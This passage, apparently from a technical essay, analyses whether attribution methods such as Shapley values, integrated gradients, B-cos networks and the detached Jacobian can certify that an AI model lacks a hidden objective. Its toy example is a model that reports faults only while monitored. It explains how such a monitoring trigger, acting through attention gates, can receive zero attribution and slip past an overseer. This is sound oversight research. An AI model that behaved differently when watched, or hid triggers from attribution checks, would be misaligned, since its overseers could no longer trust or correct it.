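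Every row adds up to 1. The third network hides unmonitored faults, yet its attributions match those of the plain honest reporter. The last network is honest, but its attributions make it look suspicious. So a non-zero share does not prove dependence for DeepLIFT, although that was the one inference that held for Shapley values and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. This cannot happen with an invariant method. Integrated gradients give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for each of the first three networks, and Shapley values give 1/2 and 1/2.

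These networks are contrived, and nothing about ordinary training particularly favours them. Sensitivity to wiring can also be useful, since an overseer looking for deceptive computation cares about what happens inside the model. But DeepLIFT reduces the wiring to one number per input, and the overseer can't tell from that number whether it comes from the model's behaviour or from a pair of terms that cancel out.

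### Outputs that are already weighted sums

Instead of inventing rules for an existing network, we can build a network whose output is a weighted sum to begin with. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, define a function as dynamic linear if

f(x) = W(x)x,

where W(x) is a table of weights that may depend on the input. For a single output, feature i gets the share wᵢ(x) × xᵢ, and the shares add up to f(x). An ordinary linear model uses the same weights for every input, while a dynamic linear model computes new ones each time. The property survives stacking. If every layer multiplies its input by some matrix, the product of those matrices is one matrix that takes the original input to the final output.

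Dynamic linear models implicitly compare every input with a baseline of zeros, whether or not zeros mean anything for the data. The formula contains no explicit baseline, but as long as the weights stay finite, an input of zeros gives an output of zero, so the shares also add up to f(x) − f(0).

Biases would keep the features' contributions from adding up to the output. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, point out that a network with biases computes W(x)x + b(x), and that there is no simple way to divide b(x) among the features. In the one-neuron reporting model, the weights at (1, 1) are 1 and 1, and b(x) is −1. DeepLIFT cancels the biases by subtracting one run from another. A dynamic linear model uses only one run, so its designers leave the biases out.

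A ReLU network without biases is already dynamic linear, and its shares are each input times its gradient, but researchers have found these shares unsatisfactory as explanations. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, attribute this to the highly non-linear way such a network's weights depend on the input. The weights for a given picture produce the right total but need not resemble anything in the picture. To fix this, their CoDA Nets also require alignment, which here means only that the weights point in the same direction as the input.

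The building block of a CoDA Net is the dynamic alignment unit:

DAU(x) = w(x)ᵀx, with w(x) = g(ABx + b).

Here A and B are matrices learned in training, and g shrinks or stretches the resulting vector so that its length is at most 1. The unit's bias b is harmless because it helps to choose the weights and adds nothing directly to the output. This limit on the weights' length means the output can't exceed the length of the input, and it gets close only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. Training the network to score the correct class highly therefore pushes the weights towards the patterns that mark that class. Böhle and colleagues trained one small unit to give large outputs on 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. The main directions it learned were the three digits without the noise.

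Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found a simpler unit that can replace the weighted sums in existing designs. With w scaled to length 1, it computes

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sgn(cos(x, w)),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and sgn restores the sign. The same formula can be written as (wᵀx) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), an ordinary weighted sum multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. With B = 1 the factor disappears. With B = 2 and an angle of 60 degrees, the output falls from half the input's length to a quarter, so badly aligned weights lose most of their effect. To keep the overall sum exact and the pressure towards alignment intact, Böhle and colleagues also removed the ReLUs and the layers that normalise values across a batch of images.

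They also changed the input, because the hidden baseline would give black pixels no attribution, as a black baseline does in integrated gradients. They gave the network each colour value r together with its complement 1 − r, so that black pixels also have nonzero inputs.

They used a toy problem with two clusters of points to show how alignment changes what the weights mean. With B = 1, the best weights for the red cluster described the boundary between the clusters, so they changed when the other cluster moved. With a large B, the weights pointed at the red cluster both before and after the move. They then show roughly what pattern the network associates with the class, which is more than an exact sum guarantees. But someone who wants to know whether a hidden input controls the output also needs to know about the boundary.

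### What the aligned models achieved

Wang and colleagues converted three small language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, into B-cos models with B = 1.5. They removed every bias, including those in the attention and normalisation layers, and trained the models to sort news by topic, judge film reviews and detect hate speech. The models only classify text. The B-cos version of BERT was about one percentage point less accurate than conventionally trained BERT on news and hate speech, and 4.21 points less accurate on film reviews (89.85% compared with 94.06%).

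To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer dropped, averaged over nine amounts of masking from 10% to 90% of the words. The B-cos explanations scored 64.2, 75.3 and 59.7 on the three tasks, an average of 14.6 points above the best explanation of ordinary BERT. Because masked text is unlike normal text, they also ran a test without masking, in which they joined passages from different classes and checked how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on its own passage. B-cos scored 87.9%, 70.3% and 77.6%. It beat the best explanation of ordinary BERT on news and hate speech, but sampled Shapley values did slightly better on film reviews, at 71.3%.

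Exactness cannot explain the high masking scores. Sampled Shapley values also have an exact total, but they scored only 15.9, 36.0 and 39.6 when Wang and colleagues applied them to the same B-cos models. Both methods account for the whole output, yet they differed widely in which words they ranked as most important.

Five annotators also rated explanations of 50 texts. They found those from B-cos easier to understand than those from three alternatives, and agreed with them more. An overseer has reason to doubt the value of that agreement, since an explanation that exposed a hidden objective would presumably surprise its readers.

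In the hate-speech test, the alignment intended to make the model readable also made it rely more on a misleading cue, the word "black". Of the test texts containing that word, 49.0% had a positive label. Ordinary BERT labelled 52.9% of them positive, while the B-cos model labelled 56.9% positive at B = 1.5 and 73.5% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that faithful explanations make such shortcuts easier to find and correct.

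Groß and colleagues extended the design to graph neural networks, which process linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule. They used three benchmarks in which the parts that determine the answer are known. In one, the network classifies molecules that contain a ring with two halogen atoms. The nine classes depend on which halogen it is and how the two atoms are placed on the ring, so the network has to combine both facts. The score is the number of parts shared by the explanation's top-ranked set and the correct set, divided by the number in either set, so 1 is a perfect match.

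| Benchmark | B-cos network | Ordinary network with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs with a planted five-node shape | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Molecules with two halogens | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Handwritten digits cut into patches | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Both columns come from methods with exact sums, so the difference must come from alignment or something else about the B-cos networks. The networks may also have learned somewhat different solutions, although both classified every test case correctly on the artificial graphs. F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was lower for the B-cos networks on two real chemical datasets (0.72 against 0.80, and 0.73 against 0.79) and higher on the digits (0.93 against 0.86).

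Groß and colleagues say that the overlap measures plausibility, meaning agreement with a known answer, and not faithfulness to what the model computes. They consider faithfulness established by construction, because the prediction "decomposes exactly" into the reported contributions. The construction guarantees a correct sum at one input, but an overseer who hears that an explanation is faithful may take it to show everything the output depends on, mistaking premise 1 for premise 2.

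### An ordinary language model as a weighted sum

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, showed that many of today's general language models can be written in dynamic linear form, although nobody designed them to be dynamic linear. The demonstrations cover models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which then passes through many layers. Their weighted sums have no biases in most of these models. The steps that are not linear come in three kinds, and each is a product of two factors that both depend on the input:

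- Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of its size.
- A gated activation multiplies a number by a factor computed from the same number, such as x × sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid lies between 0 and 1.
- Attention carries information between tokens. It forms a weighted average of lists computed from the tokens, and it computes the weights in that average from the tokens as well.

Golden fixes one factor in each product (the size, the gate or the attention weights) at the value it took for the text in question, so the remaining computation is linear. The gradients of this frozen network, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, form one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output. That output is a list of numbers, and the score of any next word is a weighted sum of them, so the score also divides exactly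 among the tokens.

The function x² shows why this works. If we write it as x × x and freeze the first factor at x = 3, we get 3 × x, which correctly gives 9. The ordinary gradient of x² at x = 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 is 18, twice the right answer. Language models behave similarly. Golden's frozen version reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic, while the ordinary gradients were far off.

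An error this small confirms that the program has covered every operation in the model. It is little evidence that the shares are informative, because freezing a factor gives the right product whichever factor we freeze. The result also holds only at the exact input used for freezing. At x = 4, the frozen formula 3 × x gives 12 instead of 16. Golden reports that even a short distance away in embedding space, the matrices become "extremely different". By contrast, an ordinary ReLU network keeps the same weights throughout a small region.

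Golden replies that this matters less for language, since real text never falls at the points between words. That's a fair reply for someone who wants to understand a single answer, but an overseer has to compare texts, such as the same prompt with and without a sign of monitoring. Each prompt has its own matrices, and the first prompt's matrices guarantee nothing about the second's.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden decoded the matrices' strongest directions into words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most". In a pilot test, inserting a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" into Llama 3.1 8B made the model continue a sentence about seeing the Grand Canyon with a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". These results suggest that the rewriting captures something real about the model's computation, but they don't make it the only possible rewriting.

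### Too many exact answers

The reporting model R = F × M has several exact rewritings, all equally correct:

| Weights on (F, M) | Shares for a reported fault (1, 1) | Which factor is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| (M, 0) | 1 and 0 | M |
| (0, F) | 0 and 1 | F |
| (M/2, F/2) | 1/2 and 1/2 | each in turn, then averaged |

All three give the right output in all four cases. The first makes the model look honest, and the second makes the fault look unrelated to the report. We can take any exact set of weights and add another set whose contributions cancel at the given input, and the total stays the same.

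A model's output can be rewritten exactly as a weighted sum of its inputs without looking inside the model. For any function f and any nonzero input x, the weights f(x) × xᵢ/‖x‖² give shares that add up to f(x), but these shares only divide the output in proportion to the squared input values. An overseer therefore learns nothing about a model from the fact that its output at some input can be written as a weighted sum. Anything an overseer learns from CoDA Nets, B-cos networks or the detached Jacobian comes from how they derive their weights from the network's own steps.

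For the unreported fault (1, 0), every exact rewriting in terms of F and M gives both inputs a share of 0. M is 0, so its share is 0 whatever its weight, and the total is also 0, which leaves 0 for F. These rewritings therefore do not reveal the withheld report, and neither did Shapley values or integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0).

Böhle and colleagues' treatment of dark pixels suggests a fix. Suppose the model also receives N = 1 − M, which is 1 when nobody is monitoring. We can then write R = F − F × N and freeze the F in the product. For the unreported fault, F gets 1 and N gets −1. This describes what happened quite well, since the fault would have led to a report but the absence of monitoring cancelled it. But R = F × M still describes the same model exactly and still gives zeros, so the extra input allows the trigger to appear in the attributions but doesn't guarantee that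 it will.

### Influence through a frozen gate

The first row of the table shows what happens when monitoring works as a gate. If M only controls how much of F gets through, and the method freezes gates, then M gets exactly zero and F gets everything. An honest reporter would have the same shares, even though removing the monitoring in this case would cancel the report.

B-cos networks also contain gates of this kind. In a single B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0), the input (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to the weights and gives an output of about 0.71. The exact decomposition assigns about 0.71 to the first feature and 0 to the second, even though the second feature lowers the output by turning the input away from the weights. Setting that feature to 0 raises the output to 1.

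In a language model, the gates that matter most here are probably the attention weights. Suppose a model is about to decide whether to report a fault, and attention takes a weighted average over the earlier words of its prompt. The word "leak" adds 1 to the reporting score for each unit of attention it receives, and every other word adds 0. Suppose also that adding a sentence that says engineers will review the log raises the attention on "leak" from almost 0 to almost 1. Without that sentence, the score and all the shares are about 0. With it, the score is about 1, and the detached Jacobian attributes all of it to "leak" and none to the sentence, even though the sentence determines whether the model reports the fault.

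A trigger could therefore, in principle, control a model by steering its attention and receive little or no attribution for it. This is an inference from the algebra, since Golden did not study models with triggers. A real cue would seldom get a share of exactly zero, because its embedding may add to the output directly and information about it passes through other layers, where the method keeps part of its path. But that share would measure what the cue adds along the unfrozen path, so its size and sign need not reflect what the cue does to attention. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between features inside a language model, have the same gap because they also freeze attention.

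An overseer could expose the gate by deleting the sentence about the engineers and recomputing the attributions. The share attributed to "leak" would then fall from about 1 to about 0. But the reporting score would fall by the same amount, so comparing the two outputs would reveal just as much. Either way, the overseer would first have to suspect that sentence.

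## Contribution and dependence: what the impossibility theorems prove

Premise 2 of the certificate argument is that whatever accounts for the whole output also shows everything the output depends on. Advocates of Shapley values have come close to claiming this. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) quotes a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko as saying that Shapley's conditions guarantee that the contributions capture every influence a feature has on a classifier's output. The two switches whose effects cancelled are already a counterexample to the premise. The theorems below supply counterexamples for whatever local behaviour an overseer wants to check, which makes the failures harder to dismiss as rare cases that the overseer could reasonably accept.

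### Five models and two shares

Suppose a model f has a single feature x, whose current value is 0, and the baseline is x = 1. An overseer wants to know how the output responds if x changes by up to 0.2 in either direction. Because x is the only feature, every complete method attributes the whole difference, f(0) − f(1), to it. The table gives five models built from straight lines.

| Model | Output for x between −0.2 and 0.2 | Output from x = 0.2 to x = 1 | Share of x |
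|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0 |
| Falling | −x | rises from −0.2 to 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | stays at 0 | 0 |
| Rising, then plunging | x | falls from 0.2 to −5 | 5 |
| Flat, then plunging | 0 | falls from 0 to −5 | 5 |

The share of x is 0 in the rising, falling and flat models, although they respond to small changes in x in three different ways. The two rising models are identical near x = 0, but the share is 0 in one and 5 in the other. Each share is the correct difference between the model's outputs at x = 0 and x = 1, but those two outputs don't determine how the model behaves in between.

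We can give a model that rises near 0 any share. If its output f(x) equals x up to x = 0.2 and then continues with slope b, then f(1) = 0.2 + 0.8b and the share is −0.2 − 0.8b. Setting b = −(φ + 0.2)/0.8 gives a share of φ. For example, a share of 0 needs a slope of −0.25, and a share of 5 needs −6.5.

With one feature, only completeness matters, so the example also covers DeepLIFT. It covers dynamic linear models too, once we shift it so that the baseline and its output are both 0.

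### The general theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features by treating the overseer as running a statistical test. The overseer picks an input x, a feature j and a radius δ. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in a certain way while feature j stays within δ of its value at x, for example that the output stays flat. The alternative is that it behaves differently, for example that the output rises. The overseer sees only the attributions at x and uses a rule h to convert them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

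Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, that the rule keeps it.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the alternative, that the rule rejects the null hypothesis.

Both numbers are guarantees, since they take the worst model in each group. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. A perfect rule would score 2. The main theorem is that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, and for any rule,

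specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but did not prove one.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, feature j must vary continuously in the data over a range wider than the neighbourhood, and the baseline must have some chance of falling in that range but outside the neighbourhood. In the example above, the baseline of 1 lies outside the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Second, the class of possible models must include models that follow the chosen behaviour near x and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

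Most of the work is in an intermediate result, Theorem 3.4. Choose any behaviour near x and any number φ. Then some model in the class behaves in exactly that way near x, and every complete and linear method gives feature j the share φ. The proof follows the same steps as the example:

1. Take a model that depends on feature j alone. By linearity, the share of j is what it would be if j were the only feature.
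2. By completeness, that share is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
3. The chosen behaviour fixes the output near x but leaves the slope outside the neighbourhood free. The baseline has some weight there, so changing the slope can move the average output to any value, including the one that makes the share φ.

The main theorem follows from applying the construction twice, with φ = 0 both times, to build one model that satisfies the null hypothesis and another that satisfies the alternative. Every feature in both models then has a share of 0, so the rule receives the same list of zeros for both and must reject with the same probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

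Two different models can have the same attributions, since a short list of numbers cannot describe a whole function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the stronger result that two such models can differ in exactly the respect the overseer wants to test. Their proof yields infinitely many of these pairs and extends from single features to groups.

### What a non-zero share still proves

The theorem is compatible with the one inference that held for Shapley values and integrated gradients, that a non-zero share proves the model depends on the feature somewhere. The definitions of specificity and sensitivity show why the two only seem to conflict.

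One way to test the null hypothesis that the model ignores a feature everywhere is to reject it whenever the feature's share isn't zero. An ignored feature always gets exactly zero, so this test never raises a false alarm and its specificity is 1. But some models that depend on the feature also give it zero, so the test's guaranteed sensitivity is 0. Specificity and guaranteed sensitivity add up to 1, the same total as for a test that always reports "no dependence". The first test is still more useful because it sometimes finds a dependence, and when it does, the finding is certain.

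For both plunging models in the table, for example, the share of 5 correctly shows that the output depends on x somewhere between 0 and 1, but not whether the output changes near 0 or in which direction. A non-zero share for a sign of monitoring is therefore worth an overseer's follow-up, but a zero share doesn't show that the output is independent of that sign. In the clinical-trial study mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues made this kind of unsupported inference from values near zero.

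### Gradients and very small changes

The plain gradient, which fails completeness, does better on the five models. At x = 0 it is 1 for both rising models, −1 for the falling one and 0 for both flat ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can reach a specificity and a sensitivity of 1 in distinguishing models whose output changes noticeably within a small enough neighbourhood from those whose output barely changes. Complete and linear methods do no better than guessing at this task, because their shares also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

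The radius that counts as small enough depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result with one radius for a whole class of models, but their proof gives a separate radius for each model. No single radius works for a rich class, because for any radius the class contains a model that stays flat for half that distance and then rises. That model's gradient at the input is 0, the same as a constant model's.

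In the reporting model, R = F × M, the gradient with respect to M at the unreported fault (1, 0) is F = 1, so it reveals the trigger that both complete methods miss with a baseline of (0, 0). But R = F × M² gives the same outputs on all four inputs, and its gradient with respect to M is 2FM, which is 0 when M = 0, so here the gradient misses the trigger too.

Complete methods can also give misleading results for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, they find that the share and the slope have opposite signs in 1/4 to 1/2 of cases. Take a = 1 and n = 2, with a baseline that is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half. At x = 1, the output x² − x is 0 and its slope is 1. The average output over the baseline is 0.64,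 so the share is −0.64. A reader might infer from the negative share that raising x lowers the output, when it actually raises it.

The proof of this result assumes, without stating it, that the baseline values average zero. This assumption affects how often the signs disagree. With n = 2, they disagree for about 31% of values of a under the symmetric baseline of −0.8 and 0.8, but for only about 2% when the baseline is fixed at 0.8.

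### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem concerns models that someone could construct, and trained networks might be less prone to the failure it describes. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points and examined 20 test inputs per network.

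To establish the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input in which one feature moved by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on the copies. They then set two tasks:

- Recourse: does raising the feature lead to a higher output, on average, than lowering it? A rejected loan applicant might ask this about income.
- Spurious features: is the output unusually sensitive to the feature? They counted it as sensitive if the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

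The recourse test compared the share with a threshold, and the spurious-feature test compared the share's absolute value with a threshold. Trying 40 thresholds for each test gave a curve of true detections against false alarms.

For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the curves were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Results were similar when the features moved by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

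Part of the poor recourse result may come from how the test interprets the shares. Consider the linear model f(x) = 2x with a baseline of 0. At x = −1 the share is −2, although raising x would raise the output. Dividing the share by x minus the baseline would recover the correct slope of 2, but the test used the undivided share, in line with published applications. This sign error might also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. It doesn't explain the results for spurious features, where the test ignored the sign.

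Bilodeau and colleagues also approximated some of the attributions they tested. They used 20 steps for integrated gradients and sampled the Shapley values. For images, they used a version of Shapley values that blocks out groups of pixels, even though the question was about single pixels. Exact Shapley values might have done somewhat better, but the plain gradients were exact and did no better on images.

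### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that attributions are uninformative about a typical model. Someone with good reason to think that a model is nearly linear can learn a lot from them. Knowing only that there is a limit on how steeply the output can change is not enough, because the construction also works under such a limit. For example, the rising, falling and flat models in the table never have a slope steeper than 1.

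A worst-case standard is too strict for many users, but it suits a certificate better because the overseer wants to rule out a hidden behaviour without knowing what training has produced or whether someone has altered the model to mislead. An average success rate over ordinary models would provide little evidence about that case.

The theorem also assumes that the overseer sees the attributions at only one input. With a fixed baseline, completeness means the attributions at each nearby input add up to the output there minus the output at the baseline. Comparing these totals would show exactly how the output changes from one input to another. But this comparison uses only the totals, and the overseer could get the same information by running the model on those inputs.

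In language models, the requirement that features vary continuously holds for the numbers in a word's embedding but not for the words themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. Features with only two values can behave differently. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions and the baseline is the feature's other value, the feature's share is exactly the effect of switching it.

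A version of the argument applies to text, where each position can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a model's reporting score depends on one word of its prompt. The score is 0 if the word is "audited" or the position is blank, and −1 if the word is "unsupervised". The actual prompt contains "audited" and the baseline is blank, so completeness requires the word's share to be 0. The share would stay at 0 even if the score for "unsupervised" were −100, because that word appears in neither the prompt nor the baseline. Averaging over many baseline words would include "unsupervised", but higher scores for other words could offset its score. The extension to text is an inference from the proof, not a published theorem, and it doesn't show how often trained language models contain such patterns.

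### Completeness against local consistency

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, reached a related conclusion by counting parameters. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its inputs fall into regions, each with its own weights w and constant b, where the output is w·x + b. It seems reasonable for an explanation to stay the same throughout a region, since the model applies the same formula to every input there. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence on the input, and prove that no explanation consisting of one number per feature can satisfy both it and completeness for all piecewise linear models.

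The paper's notion of completeness is broader than an exact sum, requiring only that someone could recover the output from the attributions and the input. With D features, the formula in a region has D weights and one constant, but the explanation has only D numbers. Two different formulas must therefore share an explanation, provided the explanation varies continuously with the formula, a condition the paper doesn't mention. If the explanation and the input determined the output, these two formulas would agree at every point of the region and so be the same formula. The same reasoning applies when the attributions must account for a difference from a baseline, except in special cases such as networks without biases or an input and baseline in the same region.

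They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give:

| Input | Output | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Effect of raising x₁ or x₂ by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 or 1 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 or 1 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 or 1 |

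The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ in every row, but x₂'s share is larger than x₁'s in one row and equal to it in another. This is because the shares include changes in the output along the path from the baseline, where x₂ had the larger weight.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give shares to the biases as well. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ × ∂f/∂bₖ,

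where the bₖ are the network's biases. In the one-neuron reporting model, the bias gets a share of −1, which brings the total for a reported fault down from 2 to the correct 1. For other non-linear functions, they count whatever the gradient leaves over as an implicit bias. At x = 3, the function x² has a gradient term of 18 and an implicit bias of −9.

This keeps the sum exact and the gradients intact, but it leaves the overseer with shares that belong to no input. Those shares may make up a large part of the output, since Srinivas and Fleuret found that implicit biases in practical networks were often much larger than the explicit ones. For image models, they also merge all the terms into one picture. Blacking out the pixels this picture ranked lowest changed the network's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the other methods they tested. But the picture again has one number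 per pixel, and they acknowledge that it can't have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a theorem from *Attribution-based explanations that provide recourse cannot be robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022). An attribution method is robust here if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in the input lead to small changes in the attributions. Such methods can fail to give correct advice near points where the best direction of change switches. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with x below −1 or above 1. An applicant at −0.1 should lower x and one at 0.1 should raise it, so useful attributions would have opposite signs. A continuous attribution with opposite signs at these points must be zero somewhere between them, where it indicates neither direction although both would work. This problem arises near particular inputs, while Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem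 applies at any input if the model class is rich enough.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is easy to confuse with these results because it uses "complete" to mean that a ranking orders every pair of features. It also misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", although SHAP has both.

### Shapley values that misrank features

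The theorems discussed so far concern small changes around an input. Marques-Silva, Huang and their colleagues compare Shapley values with a stricter notion of dependence that considers every possible input. They look for minimal sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

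Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a two-feature example. One version of it has these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. With all four inputs equally likely as baselines, the average output is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, and 2 when only x₂ is known. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 1, and adding it after x₂ lowers the average by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 2, and adding it after x₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 1. The two values sum exactly to the output, but they assign all of it to x₂, the irrelevant feature.

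If x₁ meant that someone was monitoring the model, these shares would show nothing suspicious, even though the model would behave steadily only while monitored and its output would move to −5 or 3 when monitoring stopped.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such failures are among small models. They took all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features with a yes/no output and computed the Shapley values at each function's 16 inputs.

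| Failure | Functions where it occurs for at least one input | All function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | about 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | about 10% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | about 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | about 0.2% |

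The most serious failures are also the rarest, and the functions are a complete list rather than a sample of what training produces. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that misranking occurs for yes/no functions with any number of variables, so it is not limited to tiny models. It can also occur with continuous outputs. Létoffé and colleagues construct smooth models, and models whose steepness has a fixed limit, in which the relevant feature gets a score of zero and the irrelevant one gets a nonzero score.

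### Replies on behalf of Shapley values

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were never meant to answer the questions these results test them on. Shapley values divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the features, and they do so correctly in every example above. Caraker and colleagues say their own theorem is no criticism of SHAP because it "correctly computes Shapley values for each model". Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, address the similar objection that a mismatch between two measures of importance need not be a problem. They reply that people who see a large value will assume that the feature matters to the prediction. They also prove that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature.

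The defender is right about the definition, but accepting it means giving up premise 2. If Shapley values only divide a difference, an overseer cannot use them to conclude that a model is indifferent to monitoring. The certificate is therefore unsupported, whether the method or the user is to blame for the misuse.

Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula but change the game, which is the rule that assigns a value to each group of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the misranking to the usual game, in which a group's value is an average output. In one game that avoids the problem, a group gets 1 if its features' present values guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the reporting model, when a fault goes unreported, M gets the whole score, because a lack of monitoring guarantees no report. When a monitored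 machine has no fault, M gets 0, so this game also removes the false alarm that occurred under the averaged baseline.

These scores add up to 1 for every prediction, whatever the model's output, so the exact sum no longer provides any information about the output. They are also hard to compute, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that its proposed games are at least as hard as the usual one. To know whether some words of a prompt guarantee a language model's answer, an overseer would have to check that no text in the rest of the prompt could change it, including triggers the overseer has not thought of.

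## Why input attributions do not determine an objective

Even if an overseer overcame these difficulties and knew exactly which inputs a model's output depends on, the certificate argument would still depend on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is that a hidden objective affects outputs through the inputs. Premise 4 is that the objective therefore appears in the attributions in a form an overseer can recognise.

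Premise 3 holds except when an objective calls for the same action in every situation, because such an objective cannot be detected from how the outputs vary. For example, a model built to conceal every fault would compute R = 0, so Shapley values and integrated gradients would give F and M zero at every input and against every baseline. A model with a broken transmitter would get the same zeros. Premise 4 is much weaker, and how it fails depends on what it means to have an objective.

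### What it takes to have an objective

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats the precise definition of a goal as an open problem. Existing accounts of what a goal is require different kinds of evidence.

On one account, an objective is a pattern in behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises it, holds roughly that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system has goals, and that we can only say how useful it is to model the system as if it had them. Orseau and colleagues turned this into a test that calculates the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". The evidence is a record of behaviour, which must come from situations where having the goal would affect what the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze that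 contains no cheese. A mouse that wants cheese can do no better there than wander at random, so its wandering can't show whether it wants cheese.

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does, so it might classify their example of a rock blocking a pipe as an agent. They instead test whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will change its choice, provided it has a chance to learn about the move. A further experiment can separate ends from means by making the mouse's position irrelevant to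 whether it gets cheese. Changes in the ice then stop affecting its choice, which shows that it cared about position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these identify the right decisions and objectives, but only under the strong assumptions that the agent always chooses optimally and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way the agent can respond to. With a frozen model, meeting the second assumption may mean retraining it under changed consequences.

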